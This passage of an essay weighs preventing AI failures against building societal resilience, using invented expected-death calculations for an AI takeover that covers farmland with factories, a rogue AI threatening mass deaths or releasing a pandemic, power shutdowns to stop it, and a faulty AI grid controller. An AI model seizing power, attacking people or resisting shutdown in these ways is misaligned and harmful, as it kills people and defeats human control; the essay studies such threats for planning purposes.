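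Suppose a failure has a 10 percent chance of happening and would kill 10 million people if nobody had prepared. The expected toll is 1 million deaths. Halving the chance of failure would reduce that to 500,000, and so would preparing well enough to save half of the victims. Doing both would reduce it to 250,000. Whichever measure comes second saves only 250,000 expected lives, because the first has already prevented some of the same deaths.

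Suppose that an AI holds effectively all power and starts covering farmland with its own factories. A four-month grain reserve would delay hunger by only four months. People couldn't use the manual switches in power stations, because machines would control the buildings. Resilience would save almost nobody for long, so only measures that take effect before the takeover would be useful. In this case Greenblatt's point holds, and a better estimate of who kills whom would not improve the plan.

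Resilience may still help to stop the takeover before it reaches that stage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates situations in which regaining control is impossible from those in which it is possible but extremely damaging. In the second kind, a government might have to shut down data centres, networks or even the power supply, which could itself kill people. Leaders would be more willing to order the shutdown in time if there were enough food, medicine and backup power.

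In another invented example, a rogue AI will kill 1 million people unless the government cuts the power, which will certainly stop the AI but will kill 100,000 people. If the government isn't sure that the threat is real, cutting the power reduces expected deaths only when the chance that it is real exceeds 10 percent. If stockpiles and generators reduce the deaths from the shutdown to 10,000, the threshold falls to 1 percent, so the government can act on weaker evidence.

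A lower threshold would also lead to more shutdowns over false alarms, and each would still kill people. The power might have to stay off until engineers were confident that the AI couldn't start again, so a few days' supplies might not be enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adds that good preparation could deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making it less certain of success. Deterrence works only if the AI weighs its chances sensibly.

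Greenblatt gives another reason to prepare. Measures that don't stop a takeover in the long run could still reduce deaths from failed attempts, such as a deliberately released pandemic. Vaccines and protective masks would be useful against a rogue AI's early attacks even if a later one succeeded.

A grid failure gives almost the opposite result. Suppose that over a century the cold region has two long winter blackouts caused by its AI controller and four caused by storms. Each blackout kills 850 people through cold or lack of care and 100 through looting. In each of the two AI-caused blackouts, the controller's equipment kills another 50. The total is 5,800 deaths. A perfect controller would prevent 2,000 of them. Heated halls, spare batteries and clinic generators would prevent the 5,100 deaths from cold or lack of care, because they would also work after the storms. For this region, resilience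 is the better choice if the costs are similar.

Which approach saves more lives worldwide depends on how likely a takeover is. In the invented model of three catastrophes, halving the chance of a takeover prevents 40 million expected deaths if that chance is 1 percent, but only 1.2 million if it is 0.03 percent. Halving all the deprivation deaths prevents about 8.5 million in either case. These figures ignore costs. The two approaches also often need people with different skills, so moving AI researchers from testing models to managing grain stores would help little.

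Chin reaches a similar position without using numbers. The companies nearest the hazard may be able to avoid harm at the lowest cost, so it makes sense to start upstream, but Chin doesn't think upstream measures are enough.

### Two mistakes about human reactions

A threat model that leaves out human reactions because no AI performs them can underestimate the harm. In the winter grid failure, a model that covered only the controller's own acts would predict 50 deaths instead of 1,000. It would also miss decisions that could make the disaster worse, such as sending rescuers to chase looters or banning food exports.

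Leaving human reactions out of a threat model amounts to predicting that nobody will react. Although these reactions are harder to predict than the load on a power line, it would be better to work through both a violent scenario and a calm one, since New York's blackouts of 1977 and 2003 show that both can happen in the same city.

Analysts make the opposite mistake if they conclude that the AI had nothing to do with a shooting because a man pulled the trigger. The police would be right to arrest the gunman at the filling station. But if the investigation ended there, the power company might keep installing updates without testing them, and people might be fighting over diesel again the next winter.

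The investigators should also apply the but-for rule. They may not be able to tell from one case whether he would have fired with the power on, but they could compare districts that lost power with similar ones nearby that kept it. If shootings rose only in the districts that lost power, the blackout probably contributed. An equal rise in both groups would probably have another cause.
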